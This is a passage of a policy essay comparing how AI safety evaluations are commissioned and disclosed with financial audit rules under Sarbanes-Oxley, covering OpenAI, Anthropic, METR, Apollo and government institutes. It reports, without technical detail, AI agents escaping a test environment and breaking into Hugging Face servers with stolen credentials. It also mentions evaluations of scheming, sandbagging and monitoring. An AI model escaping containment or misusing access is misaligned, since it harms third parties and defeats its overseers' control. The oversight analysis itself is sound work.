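The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs an AI company's money. They also have staff who can work with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, which private evaluators often can't see.

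The institutes have nonetheless relied on developers' consent for access. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then tested OpenAI's o1 together and published a joint report in December 2024. Developers learn the findings before release and normally summarise them in the system card, a document on testing and safety that they publish with a new model.

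A government can therefore choose its own testers and methods, but it still depends on the company for access to the model. This is better than a company picking its own examiner, since OpenAI can't replace the institute's staff with friendlier ones. OpenAI can still decline to take part, or it can provide the model so late that the testers have only a few days.

### Who sets the scope and the access

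OpenAI arranged outside evaluations of how well GPT-5, released in 2025, could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. The evaluators used their own methods. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model, and gave those testing for biological and cyber risks versions with some safeguards removed. Several could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test when its answers alone might not.

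OpenAI used outsiders differently for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. The company tested how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user retrained it. It ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to review the methods and results, because few organisations outside the large developers have the necessary computing equipment. OpenAI adopted some of the reviewers' recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the others. Reviewers who see only the company's experiments can find mistakes in them but can't easily discover a danger the company didn't test for.

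The Frontier Model Forum recommended giving evaluators "only the minimum information necessary" for security reasons, since anyone who stole a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) could copy the model. But evaluators often can't tell what they need to see until they have started looking. Enron's auditors knew about the accounting that pushed limits because they could see the books, while WorldCom's managers kept Andersen out of the ledger that contained the false entries.

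The same problem may have affected an investigation in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI in September, citing a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit, allowed data from only one week of the operation and limited other access. The office also pointed to nearly 20,000 posts that researchers found later, and suggested that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

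If the newspaper report the senator relied on is right, OpenAI decided how much data about its own accident the investigators could see. The senator was writing as a critic, and there can be ordinary reasons to restrict data during a security investigation. In a financial audit, management also keeps the records, so an audit committee can't fully prevent it from limiting what the auditor sees. But the auditor can refuse to give an opinion if the records are incomplete.

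### The 2026 pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI has since agreed to let some evaluators work on its premises. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outsiders the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

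The access falls short of that promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, describes six weeks of work with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and states that Transluce does not have employee-level access. OpenAI approves each staff member Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

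The four "embedded assessors" have quite different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in one OpenAI training run, the company's largest of its kind so far, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access and resources. OpenAI described its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, and Mowshowitz thought that arrangement looked much like contract work.

Many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz shared the criticism but welcomed the pilots, because OpenAI had set them up without being legally required to and had picked credible evaluators. Both reactions seem fair. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so the terms may still improve.

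OpenAI also influences what evaluators in general are expected to do. In September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle was that the company should have time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it. Computer security researchers follow a similar custom to keep criminals from exploiting a flaw before it is repaired. The custom is harder to justify when the finding is about a company's conduct and publishing it would not help an attacker.

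### Who receives the findings and who may publish them

In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators could publish research from their work only if it wasn't commercial, revealed no confidential information without permission, and had OpenAI's written approval. In one extract, confidential information included the evaluator's own work for OpenAI and the terms of the contract. In another, it included anything the evaluator had discovered by using a model that was unreleased at the proposed publication date.

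Under these terms, an evaluator who found that an unreleased model could help design a weapon could tell OpenAI but not the public, at least until OpenAI released the model or gave permission. If OpenAI decided not to release the model but kept using it internally, the restriction could last much longer. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it listed several reports that evaluators had published after such a review, including METR's on GPT-5. OpenAI therefore does give permission, but readers can't tell whether it has ever refused.

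Evaluators also publish findings through the developer. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes tests for strategic deception, covert scheming and sabotage that Apollo ran for the system card of GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. A system card puts the evaluator's findings where journalists and customers will look for them, but the developer decides how much of the evaluator's report to include.

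METR used a different arrangement for a study of several developers. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participant shared its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR sent each company a private report, the companies approved which non-public information could be disclosed, and METR wrote the public report. METR plans to repeat the exercise at intervals instead of waiting for new releases, so companies have less control over the timing, though they can still refuse to take part.

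A smaller review in the summer had a different main audience. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee examined OpenAI's internal monitoring with the company's cooperation, and their full report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

The November pilots give evaluators stronger rights than the 2025 contracts did. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then say how the removals affect its conclusions.

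Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from its staff. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to similar removals, but it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is the closest of these arrangements to Section 301, because somebody other than management is entitled to the full findings. But as far as the announcement shows, the committee didn't choose the evaluator or set the terms.

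The table compares these arrangements with an ordinary financial audit.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who sets scope and access | Who gets the findings | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing before release, 2025 terms | OpenAI | OpenAI offers to; some evaluators decline | OpenAI grants access; evaluators often use their own methods | OpenAI | The evaluator, with OpenAI's approval |
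| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | Both negotiate; OpenAI decides on further requests | OpenAI and a board committee | Transluce, after removals and only on released models |
| METR's report on several developers | METR and the companies agree | METR, from donations | Companies grant access | Each company, privately | METR, once companies approve non-public details |
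| UK and US government institutes | The government, if the developer takes part | Taxpayers | Both negotiate | The government and the developer | The institute; the developer in its system card |
| Audit of a listed US company | The audit committee | The company, at a fee the committee sets | Law and auditing standards set a minimum | The audit committee | The auditor must give an opinion, which the company files |

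In all four AI arrangements, the developer can limit what the evaluator sees. Funding varies more, and in three of the arrangements the developer pays no fee. Evaluators have therefore gone further than auditors in doing without their clients' money, but they have much less protection if a client refuses to cooperate.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk to it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

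The researchers disagreed. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

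In the letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three also said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company.

The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share information that the company's rules forbid sharing, and a company may have legal reasons not to describe what happened. Korbak's account is more specific than OpenAI's, but it is one side of an employment dispute. Without the messages to METR, outsiders can't tell who is right.

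Employees who read about the dismissals can't tell either, and may decide to say less to evaluators, much as some of WorldCom's finance staff kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs. An evaluator can inspect a model without employees' help, but it may need employees to tell it that a team skipped a test or that managers overruled a warning. If OpenAI's rules for talking to METR were clear and reasonable, publishing them would have reassured the remaining staff.

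### What the law requires

The main laws and codes on advanced AI mostly leave the choice of evaluator to the developer, and some don't require an evaluator.

The European Union has the most detailed provisions. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter also commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless the model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the full process, or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days.

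The developer appoints the evaluator under the code. When it sends the EU's AI Office its report on the model, it must include or link to available external reports, as far as confidentiality allows. Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to do the work, whatever the developer prefers. The Commission's powers to enforce these parts of the Act began in August 2026, so there is little experience of how it will use them.

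California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer can apparently comply by reporting that no outsider was involved. The financial expert rule in Section 407 of Sarbanes-Oxley works similarly. SB 53 does not specify who should appoint an evaluator.

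SB 53 also forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who report serious dangers. It protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with power to investigate. It doesn't list private evaluators, so an employee who takes the same concern to METR may have less protection.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, neither requires AI developers to hire an outside auditor nor specifies who should choose one. It relies on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. An early draft required an annual audit, but legislators removed that requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law.

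Other state bills would have required audits. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year, publish a redacted version of the report and send a copy to the attorney general. Bills introduced in Michigan and Illinois in 2025 also called for annual outside audits. All three left the hiring to the developer. Under SB 1047, a public official would also have received the findings, but the auditor would still have depended on the developer for its next contract.

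The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June 2026 called for a framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The government does the testing, so developers don't choose the examiner, though they can formally decline to take part. An October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, described the resulting system as licensing in practice.

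The White House then obtained promises of private audits. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed voluntary commitments, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers in the commitments: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the approach as self-regulation. OpenAI has presented its November pilots as part of keeping these commitments.

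The companies have now agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, Stan (2026) reported on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Their dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January, so they may choose their auditors before they have settled the standards for the auditors to check. An agreement that the company will hire the auditor also leaves open whether its executives or its directors choose the auditor, a question Congress answered for financial audits in 2002.

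## Who should commission and receive AI evaluations

Congress gave independent directors the power to choose a company's financial auditor. An AI developer could similarly let a committee of its board hire the company's safety evaluators. Executives would no longer choose the evaluators, but the committee's members might still hope for a favourable result.

### Who loses when an evaluation is wrong

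Shareholders usually lose when a company's accounts are false, because they pay too much for their shares or leave bad managers in charge. A director who serves them therefore has a reason to want a strict auditor. A shareholder who is about to sell gains from inflated profits, but shareholders' interests still align with accurate accounting closely enough to support Section 301.

When an evaluator misses a dangerous ability in an AI model, much of the harm could fall on people outside the company, such as patients at a hospital that hackers shut down. This changes a director's interests. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and would lose $2 billion by delaying a model. The model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that destroys the company and does $5 trillion of damage to everybody else.

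Shareholders can lose at most the company's value, so their expected loss from the release is $1 billion, half the cost of the delay. The expected loss to outsiders is $5 billion. A director who faithfully served shareholders would release the model. If an honest evaluation might lead a regulator to block the release, that director would also have a reason to prefer a lenient evaluator.

Independence from management therefore helps AI evaluations less than it helps audits, but it still helps. An executive may want to hide a flaw that would embarrass one team, while directors want to hear about anything that could drive away customers or lead to lawsuits. Directors are likely to want accurate findings for their own use. Their interests differ from the public's mainly over rare disasters and whether findings should be published.

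### Public-benefit duties, trusts and liability

Some developers have tried to widen the interests their directors serve. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed to sell shares to the public. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

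A director of such a company can lawfully vote for a delay that costs shareholders money. But Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance shareholders' interests against the public's. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the legal form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders or align their incentives with the public's. The duty to balance these interests therefore puts little pressure on directors who don't want to be cautious.

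Anthropic created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and gave it special shares that elect part of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the aim as committing the company to safety while still letting investors earn profits. Letting such a trust choose directors deals with the incentive more directly than a duty does, as long as the trustees are independent and can enforce their choices.

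Liability can make shareholders themselves want a strict evaluator. If a developer had to pay for all the harm its models caused, a $100 billion accident would cost the $1 trillion company $100 billion. In the $5 trillion example, liability adds no incentive because shareholders already lose their whole investment. Joshua Ronen's plan for audit insurance has the same limit. Brundage and colleagues list clear liability rules among the conditions for good AI auditing, and such rules would help most with accidents that a developer can afford to pay for.

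### Six possible commissioners

The table applies the four premises behind Section 301 to the main candidates.

| Commissioner | Would evaluators want to please the developer? | Whose interests would it serve? | Could it judge evaluators? | Would it really control the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Yes | The company's and its own | Yes | Yes |
| Board safety committee | Less, if it really decides | Mainly shareholders' | With expert members or advisers | Partly, since management supplies most information |
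| Internal audit function | Less, if the board protects it | The board's | Often | Only if the board controls its budget |
| Trust or nonprofit parent | Less | Its mission's, if it has no stake in profits | Depends on its members | Depends on its power over the board |
| Government body | Little | The public's, mixed with political aims | Yes, especially on weapons and cyberattacks | Yes, if the law guarantees access |
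| Body that assigns evaluators from pooled fees | Little | Depends on its legal duties | Yes, if it hires specialists | Yes, though access still needs legal backing |

Executives know the models best and can give an evaluator access within hours. They will always need to commission some tests, because an engineer who wants to fix a flaw before release can't wait for a committee. But outsiders should not treat those tests as an audit, because an evaluator that executives chose and can decline to rehire has the same reason to be lenient as a company auditor had before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

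A board safety committee would be the closest equivalent to the audit committee in Section 301. Like an audit committee, it could veto an evaluator's dismissal even if management had led the search for that evaluator. This would help when executives want to replace one after a critical report. The committee would probably be weaker at setting the scope of evaluations, since part-time directors may not know which tests are missing.

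Internal auditors could tell them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a permanent team that reports directly to the board and has, at least by design, unrestricted access to the company's information. It could work at three levels:

- Model-level audits check, for example, whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how a model really behaves.
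- System-level audits check the controls around the model, such as who can reach its weights and how staff respond to incidents.
- Governance-level audits check who can approve a release and who can override a warning.

Outside evaluators now work mostly at the first level. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone gives boards similar assurance about the third level.

In the mixed arrangement that Gomez and colleagues describe, a chief audit executive inside the company works with outside specialists. This makes it easier to limit who sees the most sensitive material. The board approves the audit plan, and directors would gain a full-time employee whose job includes telling them what management left out.

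That employee still draws a salary from the company, and WorldCom's internal auditors reported mostly to the CFO whose fraud they uncovered. The board would have to control the team's budget and the appointment of its head. Gomez and colleagues concede that in-house and mixed teams raise more doubts about independence than a fully outsourced one, and they cite Schuett's earlier warning that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-run companies. Internal auditors also work for the board, so they do not solve the problem of harm to outsiders.

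A government body can represent those outsiders, and legislation could give it access that a company can't refuse. But a government may want its country's developers to stay ahead. Gomez and colleagues cite evidence that both the American and Chinese governments expect to manage AI risks as they appear instead of restricting development beforehand. Officials with that outlook might hesitate to commission an evaluation that could delay a leading model.

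Having an independent body assign evaluators would come closest to the system Gujarat used for environmental audits. Each large developer would pay into a fund, and the body would choose the evaluators, set their fees and pay them. It could also copy Gujarat's re-checks more easily than a financial regulator could. If the developer preserves the exact version of a model, a second evaluator can run the same hacking tests on it a week later. Judgments such as how much AI is speeding up a company's own research are harder to re-check.

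Like any central appointing body, it would need strong protection from companies and politicians. It would also have to avoid fees as low as those for England's council audits.

Different people can hold the four powers, so nobody has to pick a single row of the table. Payment is the easiest to separate. If Pensamiento and Valdés's results also hold for AI evaluations, a developer could pay as long as somebody else chose the evaluator and set the fee. The developer could also keep a right to object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as poor security, without choosing the replacement.

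The body that chooses the evaluator should also decide whether to renew the appointment. If an outside body made the first appointment but executives decided on renewal, the evaluator would soon be trying to please the executives. Control over access is hard to take from the company, which runs the computers, but the commissioner can write a minimum level of access into the contract and let the evaluator publish any refusal. The findings can go to several recipients at once, and a full report that goes to a board committee and a regulator on the same day is much harder to suppress than one that goes to executives first.

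### Proposals for deeper audits and their critics

Even a well-chosen evaluator can have too little access to information. Brundage and colleagues call for "frontier AI auditing", in which outsiders with deep access to confidential information check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards. The audits would cover the whole organisation as well as individual models, and would consider deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction.

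The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the fourth, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for advanced AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, then, even an audit commissioned by an ideal body would have to take some of the company's statements on trust.

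To keep auditors independent, they propose compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. These safeguards would reduce the damage when a company chooses its own auditor, but on their own they would leave that choice with the company.

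In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a possible law in November with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI can take over its own improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Under the plan, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

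Embedding evaluators improves access, the power that Section 301 changed least, because an evaluator working among the staff can notice things that nobody thought to put in a report. Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was getting employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its criteria for evaluators are sensible, and include expertise in testing advanced models and holding no shares in the company under evaluation, but Anthropic wrote them and applies them itself.

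David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it covers, for example because only large firms can afford to comply. The charge has some force because Anthropic already works with outside evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. Amodei also argues openly that a leading company is best placed to move competitors towards its own practices.

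But a proposal can benefit the company that makes it and still be good, and the risk of capture depends heavily on its details. If developers choose the evaluators and help write the standards, the largest developers can shape both. They gain much less if an outside body assigns evaluators and charges each company according to its size.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had criticised an earlier essay by Amodei on different grounds. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Sacks and Karpf want different things from government, but both give reasons not to let developers choose their evaluators. Congress may not act soon in any case. Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario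 Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

### Experts, secrets, deadlines and scarce evaluators

A rule modelled on Section 407 would make a developer disclose whether its safety committee includes an expert and, if not, explain why. Evidence from audit committees suggests that the benefit would be modest, especially if the expert lacks standing with management. A safety expert would also be harder to define than a financial expert, because the field has no licence or standard career.

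Many clearly qualified people have worked for developers. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent in September 2026, once led safety research at OpenAI. A long waiting period would exclude people like him and leave the committee with members who know less. Disclosure would still be easy, and it would let outsiders see whether anybody on the committee could recognise an inadequate test. It would probably help more to give the committee a legal right to hire advisers at the company's expense, as audit committees have.

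The need for secrecy limits who can receive the findings, because an evaluation may describe how to misuse a model or reveal a training method that competitors would copy. Gomez and colleagues suggest releasing information in tiers, letting auditors work only in a secure room, and limiting how long they have access. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the auditing team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. These methods can protect secrets while letting people outside management receive the findings.

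The pace of model releases is a bigger obstacle to copying the audit committee. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days. A commissioner that held a tender before each release would either delay the release or finish too late. It could instead appoint an evaluator for a fixed term, say three years, to cover every model released in that time. If the term isn't renewable, the evaluator also has less to gain from leniency. Test results go out of date fastest, because people find new ways around a model's safeguards. A review of who can approve a release stays useful for longer. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them no longer holds.

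The small number of evaluators limits all of these designs. Random assignment does little if only one organisation can test for a particular danger. An assigning body would at first send developers the same evaluators they already use, but a developer could no longer drop one. The body could also use its fund to train new evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations with different specialities could work together on one audit.

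### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Audit committees have no such power. OpenAI agreed to this arrangement with California's attorney general in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove every director of the business.

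Normally, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated substitute decides whether the model is safe to release. The committee has to intervene to change that decision, so it first needs to know about the danger. It will receive Transluce's full findings but apparently didn't choose Transluce. It could perhaps use its authority over safety procedures to demand a different evaluator.

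The foundation's interests are also mixed. It owns 26 percent of the business, so halting a release could reduce the money it has for charity. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Christiano observes the company's board without a vote. These arrangements reduce the conflict for the two of them, but the foundation still has a financial stake in the company.

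OpenAI's history is a reason to doubt that legal authority is enough. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, as it had an undisputed right to do. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. A later review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not a disagreement over safety, but a committee considering whether to block a valuable model would still have to expect similar resistance. A committee may find it easier to choose an evaluator than to stop a release, because that is a smaller step and less likely to provoke a revolt.

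### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has more explicit powers over evaluators. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that assess its models and explain its decisions, as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic, since 29 April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers the company selects. The company must also brief the trust regularly.

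This lets the trust veto the choice, but management still proposes it. Even audit committees with full legal authority often end up in much the same position. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes a version of the policy from earlier in 2026 that required the trust's approval in one other case. If Anthropic justified going ahead partly on the grounds that its model added little to existing risks, both the board and the trust had to approve the report. An independent review was compulsory only if both the model was "highly capable", which was a very high bar, and Anthropic judged that it had significantly redacted the report.

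The trust's powers over reviewers come from company policy, and Anthropic changes that policy often. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, ten weeks after the version that gave the trust these powers. It has a section on selecting external reviewers, but a later version could in principle weaken the trust's role. An audit committee's powers are harder to take away, because a company that removed them could lose its stock exchange listing.

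Two documents that METR published in November show how outside review now works at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. So an evaluator working with a developer's consent can publicly disagree with that developer, at least when the disagreement stops short of calling the models dangerous.

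Readers can't easily check who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers the same work, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely and list the important evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since speeding up competitors could be dangerous, but it also matches Anthropic's commercial interest. A recipient with the unredacted report and no stake in the company could judge whether the redactions were justified.

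The trust might be that recipient, if its members can understand the evidence. Anthropic says the members have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The newest member is Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Such a body could still ask why Anthropic wanted to replace a reviewer, but it would need advisers to tell whether the reviewer had run the right tests.

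The trust's independence depends on how its members are chosen. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and trustees now choose their successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trust agreement was not public in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026).

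### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so one company now has both a financial auditor covered by Sarbanes-Oxley and evaluators of its AI. Section 301 now applies to the audit of its accounts, subject to the phase-in for new listings, and Section 407 requires it to disclose whether its audit committee has a financial expert. According to Anthropic, one of its directors, Chris Liddell, was chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, so he would probably qualify.

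Anthropic told investors that it is a "controlled company" because its seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Nasdaq doesn't require such companies to have a majority of independent directors, but it does require them to have an independent audit committee.

The founders' share decides the election of three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four, one of them subject to an extra approval. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, both sat on the board at the time of the filing. Both are paid executives, so neither can pass the fee test for the audit committee. If they keep their seats, only five directors could serve on the committee, and the trust elects four of them. Nasdaq requires at least three members, so the trust's directors will normally be a majority of the committee that hires the auditor.

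The safety evaluations have a different basis.

| | Financial accounts | Safety evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | Federal law and Nasdaq's standards | Mainly Anthropic's own policy and contracts |
| Choice of examiner | The audit committee | Anthropic; the trust approves reviewers of Risk Reports |
| Payment | Anthropic, at a fee the committee sets | Varies; METR's policy is to take no fee |
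| Effect of withholding evidence | The auditor can refuse to give an opinion | METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions |
| Findings | The committee gets the auditor's reports; the public gets an opinion | Anthropic sees the evidence; METR publishes what remains after redactions |

Anthropic's accounts therefore get the stronger protection, although its investors already have good reason to want them accurate. Its prospectus doesn't clearly establish who has final authority over releasing a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board make such decisions.

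A stock market listing creates some legal pressure on safety. Shareholders could sue Anthropic if it misled investors about its models' risks or the trust's powers. But they could recover only what they lost on their shares, so the threat of a lawsuit encourages Anthropic to inform investors accurately more than to protect everyone else.

Public shareholders may also put pressure on the trust. Kahn expected the listing to increasingly strain Anthropic's unusual structure, and according to Mowshowitz the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. Many employees own shares, so they too would lose money if a cautious board held back a profitable model. Vacancies can also weaken the trust. In October one of its four board seats was empty, and under the charter then in force the chief executive would have broken a tie, loops noted.

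If an Anthropic executive wanted to replace the financial auditor after bad news, the directors, most of them elected by the trust, would have a legal right to refuse. If the executive wanted to stop working with METR, the trust could reject the next reviewer of a Risk Report, but only while company policy gave it that power.
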